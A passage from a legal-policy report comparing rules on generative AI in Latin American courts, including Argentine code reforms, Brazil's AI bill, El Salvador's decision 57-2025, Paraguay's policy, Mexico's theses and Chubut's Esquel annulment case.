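| Fine | Invented citations that nobody checked | The lawyer, the party or both, depending on the code |
| Nullity | A judge who let AI decide the case | Both parties, who must wait for a new judgment |

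Rejection and nullity need the most care because they can hurt people who did nothing wrong. A client could lose an appeal because their lawyer omitted a declaration. If a rule voided every judgment with undisclosed AI text, a losing party could overturn a sound ruling because the judge had used AI to correct the grammar. Brazil's Amazonas court avoided that problem by exempting instrumental uses from its disclosure rule, and a code could do the same.

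### Argentine codes under revision

Several Argentine legislatures and governments have recently revised their procedural codes or begun revising them, mainly for reasons unrelated to AI. Neuquén's new civil and commercial system took effect by August 2026, and Diariamente Neuquén's *Código Civil* (2026) describes its main features as more oral hearings, digital processing and faster procedures. Digital processing is separate from generative AI, so a code can make every filing electronic without requiring anyone to check whether the rulings cited in those filings exist.

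The national Ministry of Justice set up a commission in early October 2026 to rewrite the federal code. El Litoral's *Crean una comisión para reformar el Código Procesal Civil y Comercial* (2026) reports that the commission had 60 days to produce a draft, so the deadline would be in early December if these are calendar days. The stated aims are to modernise the code and, according to Ámbito's *El Gobierno creó una comisión para reformar el Código Procesal Civil*, to introduce oral trials. An AI article in this code would bind lawyers in the federal courts but not automatically in provincial courts, although provinces have often copied the federal code.

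The judiciary of Chubut province filed Bill 60/26 on 15 May 2026, which would create one general code for non-criminal cases, including civil, commercial, labour and family disputes. In July, the legislature put the bill online with a search function and a comparison with the current code (El Chubut, *Legislatura lanzó aplicativo web para reforzar el debate sobre el nuevo Código*, 2026), and it invited public comments.

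Three appeal judges wrote the draft behind the bill. One of them, Guillermo Walter, said in October that new technologies should support judicial work without replacing human intervention, according to El Chubut's *Quedó conformada la Comisión Redactora del nuevo Código* (2026). El Chubut's *Sigue en la Legislatura el debate por el Código General* (2026) reports that the use of new technologies also came up at a hearing in September. Neither article quotes a provision on AI.

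Walter's principle states the non-delegation rule in general terms. It would add little for Chubut's judges, since the high court's directives already forbid them to delegate decisions to automated systems, as the Universidad de los Andes notes. Lawyers would need a more specific rule, such as a duty to read every ruling they cite.

Sergio Lucero, who also helped write the proposed code, described it as a base structure that the parties and the judge can adapt through case management and procedural agreements. If the final text allows this, the parties to a large commercial dispute could perhaps agree to attach a copy of every ruling they cite. Such agreements would help least with careless lawyers, who pose the greatest risk but have little reason to sign one.

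The bill would also leave a gap, because it excludes criminal cases. In 2025, an appeals court in Esquel annulled a criminal judgment in a ruling that dealt with Chubut's AI directives. A matching duty for prosecutors and defence lawyers would have to go into the code of criminal procedure.

Four bar associations have attacked Bill 60/26, but the objections in Diario Jornada's *Dura nota de los Colegios de Abogados contra la reforma civil* (2026) do not concern AI. The drafting committee that the legislature set up by Resolution 170/26 will work mainly from the judiciary's draft, and its conclusions will not bind the legislature. The committee will begin formal work in February 2027, so it still has time to add or clarify an article on AI.

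The academic paper *La Inteligencia Artificial en la administración de justicia* (González, 2026) proposes more detailed rules for AI-assisted rulings in Córdoba's *monitorio* proceedings. In this fast procedure, typically used for documented debts, the judge makes an initial order based on the claimant's papers, and the defendant can then object. AI would check the formal requirements, organise the background information and draft the initial order. The draft would have no legal force until a judge had reviewed it and adopted it as her own reasoned decision.

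González chose these cases because they follow a fixed structure and the judge examines only a limited set of questions at the start. She argues that courts are overloaded and that long delays also harm access to justice. She may underrate a risk that the same features create. If the defendant doesn't object, perhaps because he cannot afford a lawyer, the judge's first look at the papers may be the only human check in the case. A judge who approves hundreds of similar AI drafts a week could easily miss a forged signature or an unlawful interest rate.

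The proposal also relies on a doubtful reading of article 57 of the European Union's AI Act, which González treats as permitting AI-assisted judicial acts under human supervision. Article 57 covers regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under an authority's guidance. The Act's human oversight rules for high-risk systems are in article 14. González discloses that AI helped with her paper's clarity and style, but a reader still has to look up article 57 to find the mistake. A code that required lawyers to disclose AI use but not to verify citations would likewise leave readers to find the errors.

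Two bills in the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, the lower house of Argentina's Congress, touch on the subject. One covers digital evidence, defined as legally relevant information that people generate, store, send or verify with computer systems, including AI. It would apply to provincial courts only if their province expressly adopted it by local law. However, the bill describes its principles on the right to a defence, access to evidence and expert review as interpretive standards compatible with the national constitution. Lawyers could therefore cite them in a province that had not adopted the law, though judges there would not have to follow them.

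This bill would help a party who suspects that a recording is synthetic, but it would probably do nothing about an invented precedent. Although the definition is broad enough to cover a brief written by a chatbot, a brief contains legal argument, which courts do not treat as evidence.

The other bill is the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial, Transparencia Algorítmica y Protección de Datos Personales* (2026). It would set principles and controls, including human supervision, for AI that the national state designs, buys or uses. "National state" could include the federal courts, but it excludes private lawyers and the provincial courts, which hear most ordinary disputes.

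### Brazil's general AI bill

Brazil can set AI duties for all its courts with a single statute because its procedural law is national. The Senate passed a general AI bill, no. 2,338 of 2023, in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. If the deputies amend the bill, it must return to the Senate. *IA, maioridade penal e Banco Central estarão no centro da agenda* (Sobreira, 2026) lists AI among the main items on Congress's agenda for the week of 7 June 2026. It is unclear whether the deputies had approved the bill by December.

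The Senate's text classifies an AI system used in courts as high-risk if it helps judicial authorities investigate facts or apply the law and poses a risk to individual freedoms and the democratic rule of law. It excludes systems that support administrative work from this category. The European approach similarly treats AI as high-risk when it helps judges interpret facts and apply the law.

The CNJ's Resolution 615 classifies as high-risk any system that generates conclusions about how a legal rule applies to specific facts, whatever the case is about. Under the Senate's text, someone would also have to show a risk to freedoms and democracy, which is easy in a criminal trial but much harder in a dispute over a faulty refrigerator. The statute could therefore cover fewer systems than the resolution, although the CNJ could presumably keep its stricter rules for the courts it supervises.

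Litigants would gain most from the rights in the bill. People affected by a high-risk system could ask for an explanation, contest the result and request human review. A statutory right to an explanation would give litigants a stronger basis for asking about AI use than Resolution 615 does, but only if they already suspected it.

The bill regulates AI systems and the organisations that develop, supply or use them. It is not designed to cover individual filings, so if a lawyer cited an invented ruling in an appeal, the code of civil procedure and the profession's rules would still mainly apply.

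A general AI statute might have no effect on litigation. Peru's Law 31814 of 2023 lists justice among the public services in which the state wants to promote AI, but it does not require judges or lawyers to verify AI output.

### Arguments for putting AI duties in a code

The strongest reason to put AI duties in a procedural code is that a code can bind lawyers as well as judges. If an appeal and the judgment it challenges both cite the same non-existent ruling, a protocol applies only to the judgment, although both texts do the same damage to the case.

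A code also gives lawyers clearer warning. Courts can already fine dishonest or reckless conduct, but judges may disagree about whether trusting a chatbot is reckless or just careless. A legislature could settle this by making it a breach to cite a ruling without opening it, regardless of intent, and by setting a smaller fine for a first mistake that the lawyer corrects promptly. This advantage is greater in Brazil than in Argentina, where lawyers who work in several provinces would still face different rules.

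The third argument is that elected lawmakers have a better claim than court administrators to decide when a citizen should lose an appeal or pay a fine. Three judges signed Río Negro's protocol in one morning, while Chubut's legislature has held public hearings and broadcast them live. At the October hearing covered in El Chubut's *Código General de los Procesos No Penales* (2026), the provincial vice-governor, Gustavo Menna, defended the legislature as the natural place for every sector to be heard. But the judiciary wrote Chubut's bill, so the value of the debate will depend on how much legislators are willing to change.

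### Arguments for waiting

Procedural codes can fall badly out of date. The federal code dates from 1967, and El Litoral notes that it was never fully updated to match the national civil and commercial code of 2015. An article written for the chatbots of 2026 could also become outdated, particularly if it named products or assumed a certain error rate.

Legislatures can amend procedural codes faster than this history suggests. Provincia de Río Negro's *Ley N° 5780* (2025) amended 59 articles of a civil and commercial procedure code that the legislature had approved only three laws earlier. Still, a new code gets lawmakers' attention more easily than one that has been in force for ten years.

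Existing procedural codes may already contain enough duties to cover AI use. Article 34 of Argentina's federal code requires judgments to give reasons, on pain of nullity. Under Article 489 of Brazil's code of civil procedure, a judgment lacks reasons if it merely invokes a precedent without identifying that precedent's deciding grounds and showing that they fit the case. A judge cannot honestly meet this requirement with a precedent that does not exist. Lawyers also have duties, as the Santa Fe court's admonishment over invented citations showed.

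This is a good argument against adding a long chapter on AI, but it is stronger for some duties than for others. An article on verification would mostly clarify what careful lawyers and judges must already do. But a general duty to act in good faith does not clearly require a judge to disclose that a chatbot drafted part of the reasoning, so legislatures that want parties to know this will probably have to require disclosure explicitly. The case for requiring lawyers to disclose AI use is weaker, since the other side can check a brief's citations and answer its arguments however it was written.

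A short code article could cover the duties that are unlikely to change, such as human decision-making and verification, and the consequences of a breach. Technical details, such as lists of approved tools and instructions for switching off data sharing, belong in a high court protocol, which judges can amend quickly. El Chubut reports that Patricia Bermejo, president of the Argentine Association of Procedural Law, made a similar point about procedure in general at the September hearing in Chubut, when she called for legal frameworks built on principles that can respond to social change.

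Even a well-written legal provision needs people to apply it. Specialists interviewed in *La IA llega a los tribunales argentinos sin reglas claras de auditoría* (Dergarabedian, 2026) warned of obstacles inside Argentine courts to applying AI rules. A legislature can require every citation to be genuine, but unless someone in the court office has time to look up the rulings, most invented ones will be discovered only when the other side complains.

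## Rules in other Latin American countries and regional guidelines

El Salvador's standards for AI in court come from a judicial decision rather than a procedural code or court regulation. The Constitutional Chamber of its Supreme Court set them out on 13 March 2026, when it rejected a poorly argued challenge to a law on phone recordings. Paraguay's Supreme Court adopted a mandatory AI policy for its judges and staff on 4 March 2026. In Mexico, a federal appeals court used chatbots for a calculation in 2025 and set conditions for doing so, but these do not bind other courts. In several other countries, no specific rules are confirmed.

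### El Salvador's standards for filings and judgments

Four citizens had asked the Chamber to strike down article 46 of the country's law on intercepting telecommunications. Under that article, a recording authorised by one participant in a conversation is not an interception, and courts may use it as evidence. The citizens argued that such recordings violate the other person's rights to honour and privacy.

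In *57-2025 Inconstitucionalidad* (2026), the Sala de lo Constitucional de la Corte Suprema de Justicia inferred that the citizens in the case had used generative AI, though they had not mentioned using any. Their section on foreign law contained a paragraph that opened with "Perfecto. A continuación, te presento un texto" ("Perfect. Here is a text for you") and went on to describe how the text would combine the comparative analysis with the original content. The Chamber reasoned that generative AI tools usually restate an instruction before carrying it out.

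The Chamber devoted most of its decision to AI. It accepted that people may use generative AI in constitutional proceedings, but its reasoning contains several standards for them:

- They should state that they used AI and to what extent.
- A person must supervise and check the output. The Chamber took the unedited sentence as a sign that the citizens had exercised little or no control.
- Arguments must not contain false or unverified assertions. A claim that rests on them may lack the substantive basis the Chamber needs to hear it.
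- AI may not replace judges or lawyers in their functions.

For the last point, the Chamber relied on a July 2025 report by the United Nations Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers. According to the report, the right to an independent tribunal requires a human judge, and the right to choose a lawyer requires a human lawyer. The Chamber attributed this view to the UN General Assembly, which overstates the view's authority, because a special rapporteur is an independent expert who reports to the Assembly but does not speak for it.

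For judges, the Salvadoran Chamber reproduced the twelve criteria from Colombia's ruling T-323 almost word for word. Two of them, collective good practice and continuous monitoring, need a body to carry them out. The Chamber did not name one, whereas the Colombian court gave the task to the judicial council.

The criteria also address judges and court staff, but the case before the Chamber concerned a text by four citizens. The Chamber applied transparency and human control to them without explaining how an ordinary person should meet either standard. It is unclear whether a one-sentence disclosure at the end of the filing is enough, or whether the Chamber also expects the name of the tool and the instructions given to it.

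### What force the Salvadoran standards have

None of the standards appear in the operative part of the decision, which contains the orders. There, the Sala de lo Constitucional de la Corte Suprema de Justicia only declared the challenge inadmissible, told its registry to note the citizens' contact details, and ordered notification.

The standards did not determine the outcome either. The Chamber set the AI passage aside because it concerned foreign law, which does not bind the Chamber, and examined the rest of the argument. The challenge failed because the citizens had not explained why a recording by one participant violates honour or privacy. They cited a lot of case law and commentary but never applied them to article 46. They also had to contend with article 302 of the criminal code, which excludes such recordings from the offence of interfering with phone calls and lets courts use them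 as evidence.

AI may have contributed to the weak argument, since chatbot drafts often contain pages of definitions that never reach the point. The Chamber did not make that connection, though, and many people write such arguments without AI.

El Salvador's constitution gives general binding force to the Chamber's declarations that a law is unconstitutional. In this decision, the Chamber made no such declaration and never reached the merits, so its remarks on AI are obiter dicta, statements that a court does not need in order to decide the case.

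There is an argument for giving more weight to the principles the Chamber discussed. The Chamber wrote that AI use in constitutional proceedings must follow the guidelines developed in the decision. It also observed that international soft law is not binding unless national courts incorporate it in their reasoning or other state bodies do so in their decisions, and the Chamber arguably incorporated these principles in its own reasoning. The argument is fairly weak for judges, because the Chamber presented the twelve criteria as the work of a Colombian court and did not order Salvadoran judges to apply them. It is stronger for people who file constitutional challenges, since the Chamber itself decides whether to admit those challenges.

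On balance, the standards are guidance for Salvadoran judges and a serious warning to anyone who files before the Chamber.

Other laws impose some binding duties. Article 13 of the code of civil and commercial procedure requires truthfulness, loyalty and good faith, and the Chamber considers false allegations a breach of it. El Salvador also adopted a law to promote AI in February 2025. The law requires all people and companies to respect principles such as transparency and responsibility in any activity that uses AI. A national AI agency supervises compliance and can report breaches to the body that regulates the offender. These duties are very general, so it would take some interpretation to derive from them an obligation to declare the use of a chatbot in a court filing.

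The Chamber imposed no sanction on the four citizens because they were exercising a civic right, not acting as lawyers or judges. It warned that lawyers and judges should not escape controls and liability. Its footnotes cite the Supreme Court's power to suspend lawyers for serious negligence or ignorance, and the law that allows a judge to be removed for manifest ineptitude.

Leniency towards the citizens was sensible because no specific rule required them to disclose AI use. If they had deleted the chatbot's introduction, the Chamber would have had no obvious reason to bring up AI.

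The decision's description of the technology is also weak. The Chamber listed Brazil's VICTOR and Colombia's PretorIA among examples of generative AI, although courts use these systems mainly to sort and search cases. Readers of that list might think that courts had long experience with AI that writes legal arguments.

### Paraguay's mandatory policy

The Supreme Court of Paraguay approved its AI policy in Resolution 12,677 of 4 March 2026. A joint team from the judiciary and UNESCO prepared the text. The team included the court's transparency office, the Dirección de Transparencia y Acceso a la Información Pública. According to the office's *Informe de gestión trimestral (enero a marzo de 2026)* (2026), the policy's purpose is for AI to support judges and staff under ethical, responsible and transparent criteria, without replacing human intervention in decisions.

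*Operational Policy establishing guidelines for the use of Artificial Intelligence systems*, an entry in a register at Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá, classifies the policy as mandatory and in force for judges and judicial officials throughout the country. The policy contains principles, rules and prohibitions on human oversight, discrimination, personal data and information security. It does not cover lawyers.

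The policy applies to AI systems in general, including chatbots and software that organises files. According to the Universidad de los Andes, it covers planning, data collection, use and evaluation. It does not cover building and validating a model or retiring a system, although a court that stops using a tool still has to decide what to do with the data it holds.

Paraguay's duty to disclose AI use is broader than Brazil's, where judges choose whether to disclose it. AI Spectrum India's *Paraguay introduces responsible AI use in judicial system* describes an obligation to give information about AI use, particularly where it may affect rights or guarantees. CADE's *Paraguay adopts AI rules for courts, emphasising human oversight and transparency* emphasises cases where AI influences outcomes or recommendations.

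These two descriptions overlap but are not identical. If software ranked urgent cases and put a request for protection from a violent partner near the bottom, it would affect the applicant's rights without influencing the judge's final decision. The wording about rights and guarantees would clearly cover this, but the wording about outcomes might not. Both accounts use "particularly", which suggests that courts should also disclose AI use in other cases and that the duty is strictest in the cases described.

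A judge who asks a chatbot to compare two readings of a contract before ruling on it should therefore tell the parties. It is less clear whether a clerk must disclose that AI corrected the spelling of a summons. Neither account explains where the notice should appear or how detailed it should be, though whether a party can use the information depends on both. A general statement on a court website that "this court uses AI", for example, would not help someone prepare an appeal.

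Litigants in Paraguay may have another way to find out which AI tools a court has. Law 5,282 of 2014 lets Paraguayans request information from public bodies and, if a body refuses, bring an *amparo*, a fast constitutional action, before any court of first instance. The Dirección de Transparencia y Acceso a la Información Pública handled 198 requests in the first quarter of 2026, some of them about judicial information. It is uncertain whether a request would also reveal the instructions a judge typed into a chatbot, and the answer might arrive after the deadline to appeal.

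No account of Paraguay's policy mentions a penalty for ignoring it. A judge who did so could still face discipline under ordinary rules, since the Supreme Court has authority over the country's judges. UNESCO's office in Montevideo helped train judges and staff on the scope and risks of AI, which should make the policy easier to follow. The policy has no published results, though AI Spectrum India praised Paraguay early on as a "regional benchmark".

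### Mexico's complaint 212/2025

Mexico's best-known AI criteria come from a dispute over money held as security. In a Mexican *amparo*, an action against acts of authority that violate constitutional rights, a judge can suspend the challenged act while the case continues. If the suspension might harm someone else, the person who asked for it must provide a sum of money as a guarantee to cover the damage if the *amparo* fails. A party can challenge certain rulings in these proceedings by filing a *queja*, or complaint, with a higher court.

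In civil complaint 212/2025, a federal collegiate court, which is an appeals court with three judges, used ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to calculate such a guarantee, as Cuarto Poder's *Los jueces y la IA*, an opinion column in a Chiapas newspaper, recounts. The court was the Second Collegiate Court in Civil Matters of the Second Circuit, which covers the State of Mexico. It then published two *tesis*, short official statements of a legal criterion taken from a case. STJ Jalisco's *Guía Temática 8*, a course guide from a state high court, lists both:

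- Thesis II.2o.C.8 K accepts AI as a valid tool for calculating the guarantees that courts set in *amparo* cases.
- Thesis II.2o.C.9 K sets minimum elements for the ethical and responsible use of AI in court proceedings, from a human rights perspective.

The conditions in the second thesis include transparency and human supervision, according to Cuarto Poder.

Calculating a guarantee involves legal choices as well as arithmetic. Suppose a suspension prevents a creditor from collecting one million pesos. If the court assumes annual interest of 9% and expects the case to take six months, the creditor's loss is 45,000 pesos. If it assumes 12% and a year, the loss is 120,000. The result depends almost entirely on the rate and the length of the case, so a judge who chooses both and has AI multiply them delegates very little. Asking a chatbot how much the guarantee should be delegates most of the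 decision.

Using three chatbots offers some protection against an error by one of them, but less against a mistaken assumption that all three share, for example because they learned it from similar texts. A calculator would be a better check on the arithmetic, and the judge still has to justify the rate and the expected duration. Using three chatbots also sends any case data in the question to three companies instead of one. The court could avoid sharing that data by entering only the figures.

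The two theses do not bind other courts because each is a *tesis aislada* (isolated thesis), which other judges may follow if they find it persuasive. A collegiate court's criterion normally becomes binding case law only after the court has unanimously adopted it in five judgments with no contrary ruling in between. Even then, it binds only lower courts in the same circuit. So a judge in Monterrey may use AI to calculate a guarantee without following the second thesis, but would still have the ordinary duty to give reasons.

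Isolated theses can still influence judges when there is little else to cite. Jalisco's high court, for example, includes both theses in its course materials, even though the state belongs to a different circuit. Judges may remember the permission in the first thesis more readily than the conditions in the second, because the permission is a single clear statement about a familiar task and the conditions take work to apply in every case.

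On 4 September 2026, the justices of Mexico's Supreme Court approved the use of AI in their own offices without specifying a tool, a supplier or any guidelines, according to a column in Cuarto Poder. The columnist thinks the lack of rules is especially serious in the federal courts, because many of the 881 judges elected in 2025 took over courts with large backlogs and cases already in progress. An AI assistant that finds precedents and summarises files could help them learn the work faster. But new judges are less likely to notice when a summary leaves out something important, which is a good reason to set rules before they start using the tool.

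The column proposes a list of permitted and prohibited uses, secure institutional tools, a note in the case file whenever AI is used, and access to the same tools for the defence. The last proposal is unusual because most court rules in the region concern what the judge may do with AI and pay little attention to the defence's access to it. In an organised crime case with thousands of pages and hours of intercepted calls, a court or prosecutor with AI could search the material far faster than a defence lawyer without it.

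### Chile, Peru and the countries without confirmed rules

Chile's judiciary has an ethics code that touches on AI. Academia Judicial's *Acta 456* (2026), the minutes of a council meeting at the academy that trains Chilean judges, lists the code among the judiciary's main advances on AI, alongside a system called Justa and the growing use of outside software. The code includes a duty of training, which may help judges recognise invented citations but does not replace a duty to check every source. A general AI bill has reached the Senate.

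Cuarto Poder mentions that Chilean lawyers have been suspended for AI misuse involving invented citations. As in the Argentine province of Santa Fe, they were disciplined even though they had no specific duty regarding AI.

Peru passed Law 31814, which promotes the use of AI, in 2023 and approved regulations under it in September 2025. The Sala de lo Constitucional de la Corte Suprema de Justicia of El Salvador cites both as examples of Latin American rules relevant to AI in the courts. Both are binding, but they are part of a general policy to use AI for economic and social development. The law does not require judges or lawyers to verify AI output, and it is unclear whether the regulations do. The Salvadoran court also mentions Curia, an AI tool in Peru's justice system, so Peruvian courts appear to be using AI without confirmed rules of their own.

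As of December 2026, no rule on generative AI in the courts is confirmed to be in force in Ecuador, Costa Rica, Uruguay, Panama or the Dominican Republic. Courts there may have unpublished internal circulars or instructions. Judges in all five countries remain bound by the fair-trial guarantees of the American Convention on Human Rights.

The table covers the instruments in this section, and "none found" marks countries where no specific rule is confirmed.

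| Country | Instrument | Date | Mandatory? | Disclosure of AI use | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Salvador | Constitutional Chamber decision 57-2025 | 13 March 2026 | No, persuasive reasoning; some duties rest on other laws | Expected in filings, including the extent of use | None for citizens; professional or disciplinary liability for lawyers and judges |
| Paraguay | Resolution 12,677 of the Supreme Court | 4 March 2026 | Yes, for judges and court staff | Required, especially where rights or outcomes are affected | No specific penalty known |
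| Mexico | Two isolated theses from complaint 212/2025 | August 2025 | No | Transparency is a condition | No penalty of their own |
| Mexico | Supreme Court approval of AI in its own offices | 4 September 2026 | Permits use; sets no guidelines | None specified | None specified |
| Chile | Judicial ethics code with a training duty | By early 2026 | Unclear | None known | Unclear |
| Peru | Law 31814 and its regulations | 2023 and 2025 | Yes, but not specific to courts | No court-specific duty known | Unclear for court use |
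| Ecuador | None found | – | – | – | – |
| Costa Rica | None found | – | – | – | – |
| Uruguay | None found | – | – | – | – |
| Panama | None found | – | – | – | – |
| Dominican Republic | None found | – | – | – | – |

Paraguay is the only country in the table with a confirmed national rule that is mandatory and specific to AI in the courts.

### UNESCO's guidelines for courts

UNESCO has two texts on AI that are easy to confuse. Its member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It covers AI in every field and contains ten principles, including proportionality, privacy, human oversight and accountability. The Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals followed in 2025 and deal only with the justice system. Quaglia's *Entre algoritmos y justicia*, an Argentine law journal article about the guidelines and truthfulness in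 litigation, calls them the 2026 guidelines, but they are the same text.

The guidelines are for the institutions that run courts and for individual judges and staff who use AI. According to Mincom (2026), the Cuban communications ministry, they rest on 15 principles. They call for human oversight, transparency, auditability and protection of fundamental rights throughout an AI system's life, starting with the decision to acquire it. A court that followed them would therefore ask, before acquiring a system, whether it needed the system, what data the system would receive and how an auditor could later examine what the system had done.

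AI Spectrum India calls UNESCO's guidelines the first global framework of this kind. Several countries had already written their own rules or guidance for courts, including Brazil in 2020 and the United Kingdom and New Zealand in 2023. UNESCO's guidelines are most useful to courts that lack the staff or money to write their own from scratch.

The guidelines are soft law, and they are so broad that a national authority that wants to turn them into a rule would have to decide many of the details. "Transparency", for instance, could mean a public list of AI systems, a private log, or a notice in each judgment. Brazil chose the first two, while Jujuy in Argentina requires staff to tell litigants about AI use, and both could claim to respect the principle.

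Paraguay drew most directly on UNESCO's guidelines for courts, since UNESCO worked with its Supreme Court on the policy and on training. In Argentina, the Suprema Corte de Justicia de la Provincia de Buenos Aires lists the guidelines among the references for its draft regulation. El Salvador's Constitutional Chamber includes UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation in its long survey of international standards but omits the guidelines for courts, which UNESCO had already issued.

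Colombia also influenced the later guidelines. Its ruling T-323 cited the 2021 Recommendation, and Mincom says the ruling contributed significantly to the guidelines. Their lead author, Juan David Gutiérrez, is a professor at the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá, whose School of Government had submitted its views to the court in T-323. Felipe Guzmán, a consultant to Colombia's judicial council, was one of 20 external reviewers from Latin America. The Colombian judiciary and El Veinte, an organisation that had intervened in T-323, sent comments during a public consultation that covered 41 countries.

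Nearly all of the region's texts require human decisions, verification and some form of transparency. To a large extent, the courts drew on one another's texts, so one should infer less from this agreement than if they had reached the same conclusion independently. El Salvador copied Colombia's criteria and cited Chubut's directives, while UNESCO learned from Colombia and then helped Paraguay.

Borrowing from existing rules is a sensible way to write new ones quickly, and it gives judges in different countries a common vocabulary. It can also spread weaknesses, such as the lack of a reliable way to detect undisclosed use of a private chatbot.

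### The Justice Studies Center report

The Justice Studies Center of the Americas (CEJA, from its Spanish initials) is an inter-American body in Santiago that studies and promotes court reform. In December 2025 it published *Inteligencia Artificial en los Poderes Judiciales*, a report of about 40 pages with reflections and guidelines for judiciaries across the Americas, along with a companion report for public prosecutors. These were the centre's first publications to examine AI systematically.

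The separate report for prosecutors makes sense because prosecutors and judges need different limits. A prosecutor may use AI to look for evidence that supports an accusation, while a judge has to assess that evidence impartially. The duties in court rules such as Brazil's Resolution 615 also tend not to apply to prosecutors.

CEJA has no authority over national courts, so its guidelines are not binding unless a court adopts them. As of December 2026, no national text is confirmed to have adopted them. The Salvadoran Chamber discussed several inter-American documents on technology and human rights about three months after the report appeared, but did not mention it.

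## Annulment and discipline when judges misuse AI

If a judge misuses generative AI, a higher court can annul the judgment and a disciplinary body can punish the judge. The two decisions are separate, so either can happen without the other. A robbery case from Esquel, in Argentina's Chubut province, has tested both routes. An appeals court annulled the conviction in October 2025 after finding that the judgment contained a sentence written by a chatbot. In *Copiar y pegar*, Giammalva Bonfigli (2026) calls it the first Argentine judgment annulled for this reason. Chubut's high court reversed the annulment five months later.

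### The two routes

A party normally seeks annulment by appealing, but an appeals court can sometimes annul a judgment on its own initiative, as the Esquel court did. Under Chubut's code of criminal procedure, anyone seeking annulment must show that an irregularity affected a constitutional guarantee or caused a party concrete harm. Annulment usually leads to a new judgment or a new trial, not a win on the merits.

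Discipline can start with a complaint from lawyers or a referral from another court. In Chubut, a member of the judicial council investigates the complaint, and the full council decides whether to shelve it or send it to the tribunal that tries judges for misconduct. Chubut's high court also has administrative authority over judges. In Colombia, the National Commission of Judicial Discipline decides these cases, and in Brazil a court's inspectorate or the CNJ does.

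| | Annulment | Discipline |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | A party, by appealing; sometimes the appeals court itself | Lawyers and others who complain; courts that refer a case |
| What someone must prove | A serious defect in the judgment and, in Chubut, its effect on a guarantee or a party | Conduct that the law treats as a disciplinary offence |
| What the parties get | A new judgment or trial | Nothing directly |

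Article 75 of Chubut's code prohibits judges from delegating judicial functions to subordinate staff, and provides for both annulment and discipline if they do. The resulting acts are invalid, the delegation counts as misconduct, and the file goes to the judicial council. The article concerns human subordinates, and the Esquel court had to decide whether the same idea applied to software.

### A chatbot's sentence in a robbery judgment

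On 4 June 2025, Carlos Richeri, a criminal judge sitting alone, convicted a man of robbing an apartment in Esquel in November 2023. He found that the man had broken a window, climbed in and taken 2,000 pesos and 400 US dollars, and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison.

The case depended on security camera footage. According to CIJur's copy of the appeal ruling, a police officer watched footage from three nearby properties and recognised the defendant and a grey Renault Clio like the one he drove. An expert then compared the images with photographs of the man and the car and reported a close resemblance, although the images were too poor for a full comparison.

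The defence objected to this evidence because it had seen no formal records of how the police extracted the footage. It also objected that the expert's report was dated five days after the day set for the examination, and argued that the change had kept it from observing the work. Richeri rejected both objections in section IV of his judgment, writing that the defence had not shown any harm from the missing records and that experts often finish a report some days after they begin an examination.

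The appeal judges noticed a line just above that section that reads, in English, "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste". The defence had not raised the line. Carina Estefanía, the appeal judge who voted first, acknowledged that without it the court would never have discovered that Richeri had used AI.

The appeal court did not know which tool Richeri had used or what he had asked it to do. He may have written the section himself and had a chatbot tidy it up. He opened the judgment by promising to use simple language so that the accused could understand and challenge the decision, which would be an innocent reason to ask for a new version. But the section also described the footage as evidence that the prosecution had played at the trial, and a second appeal judge, Martín Zacchino, pointed out that the prosecution had never played it. Either Richeri or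 the chatbot could have made that mistake.

### What each appeal judge relied on

All three appeal judges voted to annul the judgment for defective reasons, but they did not rely on quite the same defects.

Estefanía found that Richeri had not disclosed the tool or his instruction to it, so neither the parties nor her court could trace his reasoning. The leftover line showed that he had supervised the output badly or not at all. Section IV also named people involved in the case, which suggested that he had given their names to the tool. The section's closing paragraph read as if he had weighed the evidence before ruling on its validity. She cited the code's ban on delegating judicial work and concluded that he had probably delegated this decision.

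Zacchino did not think the leftover line was enough by itself, because Chubut's directives permit generative AI. He went through the line phrase by phrase. He considered it acceptable for a virtual assistant to re-edit a draft if the user had removed personal data. He found "without citations" more serious, because readers need citations to check that a source exists and supports the argument. In his view, "copy and paste" made it impossible to tell how much of the text was the judge's. Zacchino accepted that Richeri might have had reasons, but held that nobody could check where they came from or whether they were valid.

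The third judge, Hernán Dal Verme, treated the section as a bare assertion because its author and sources were unknown, and the code does not accept a bare assertion as a reason. He asked whether the tool had information about the defendant's earlier convictions, and whether that could have affected its answer on the evidence. He also checked the record of the oral verdict for Richeri's reasoning, but found only a statement that the evidence was valid.

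None of the three judges established that a chatbot had decided anything. Estefanía thought delegation to a chatbot was probable, while Zacchino thought nobody could know. Dal Verme saw a concrete risk of delegation and left the question to the high court. They annulled the judgment because of that uncertainty, so the high court's later answer matters beyond this case.

The duties to supervise AI output and protect personal data came from Chubut's directives, which do not expressly require a judge to disclose AI use. Estefanía derived a duty to disclose from the principles of transparency and supervision. This was probably the weakest step in her reasoning, because the high court could have included that duty in the directives but did not.

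### The order for a second trial

The defence had asked for an acquittal, but the appeals court ordered a new trial before a different judge. Dal Verme reasoned that the prosecution had not caused the defect, and that an appeals court reviews how a trial judge decided a case but does not decide it again. If his court had ruled on the disputed evidence for the first time, the defendant would also have lost his right to a full review of that ruling.

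At the new trial, the prosecution could not have played the footage it had failed to play at the first, so it could not have used Richeri's mistake to correct its own. A second conviction could not have led to a heavier sentence.

The appeals court also sent the file to the high court, which supervises Chubut's judges, and asked it to investigate how Richeri had used AI.

### The high court's reversal

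Two prosecutors challenged the annulment, and on 13 March 2026 the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut overturned it in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. The second trial therefore never had to take place under the annulment order.

The high court held that an appeals court reviews a judge's written reasons, not how the judge arrived at them. Reading commentary, talking to colleagues and using software are all part of the judge's private deliberation, which the code keeps secret. A judge must give logical reasons that others can check, but does not have to list the materials behind them. The court thought that requiring judges to account for those materials would threaten judicial independence.

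The Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut still confirmed that judges must follow the directives and that human control must be real, critical and complete before a judgment is issued. But the directives regulate official conduct and do not add grounds of nullity to the code. Even a failure to anonymise data does not automatically invalidate a judgment. The court concluded that the evidence of AI use and the inability to reconstruct how Richeri wrote the text did not prove that software had replaced his judgment or harmed the defence.

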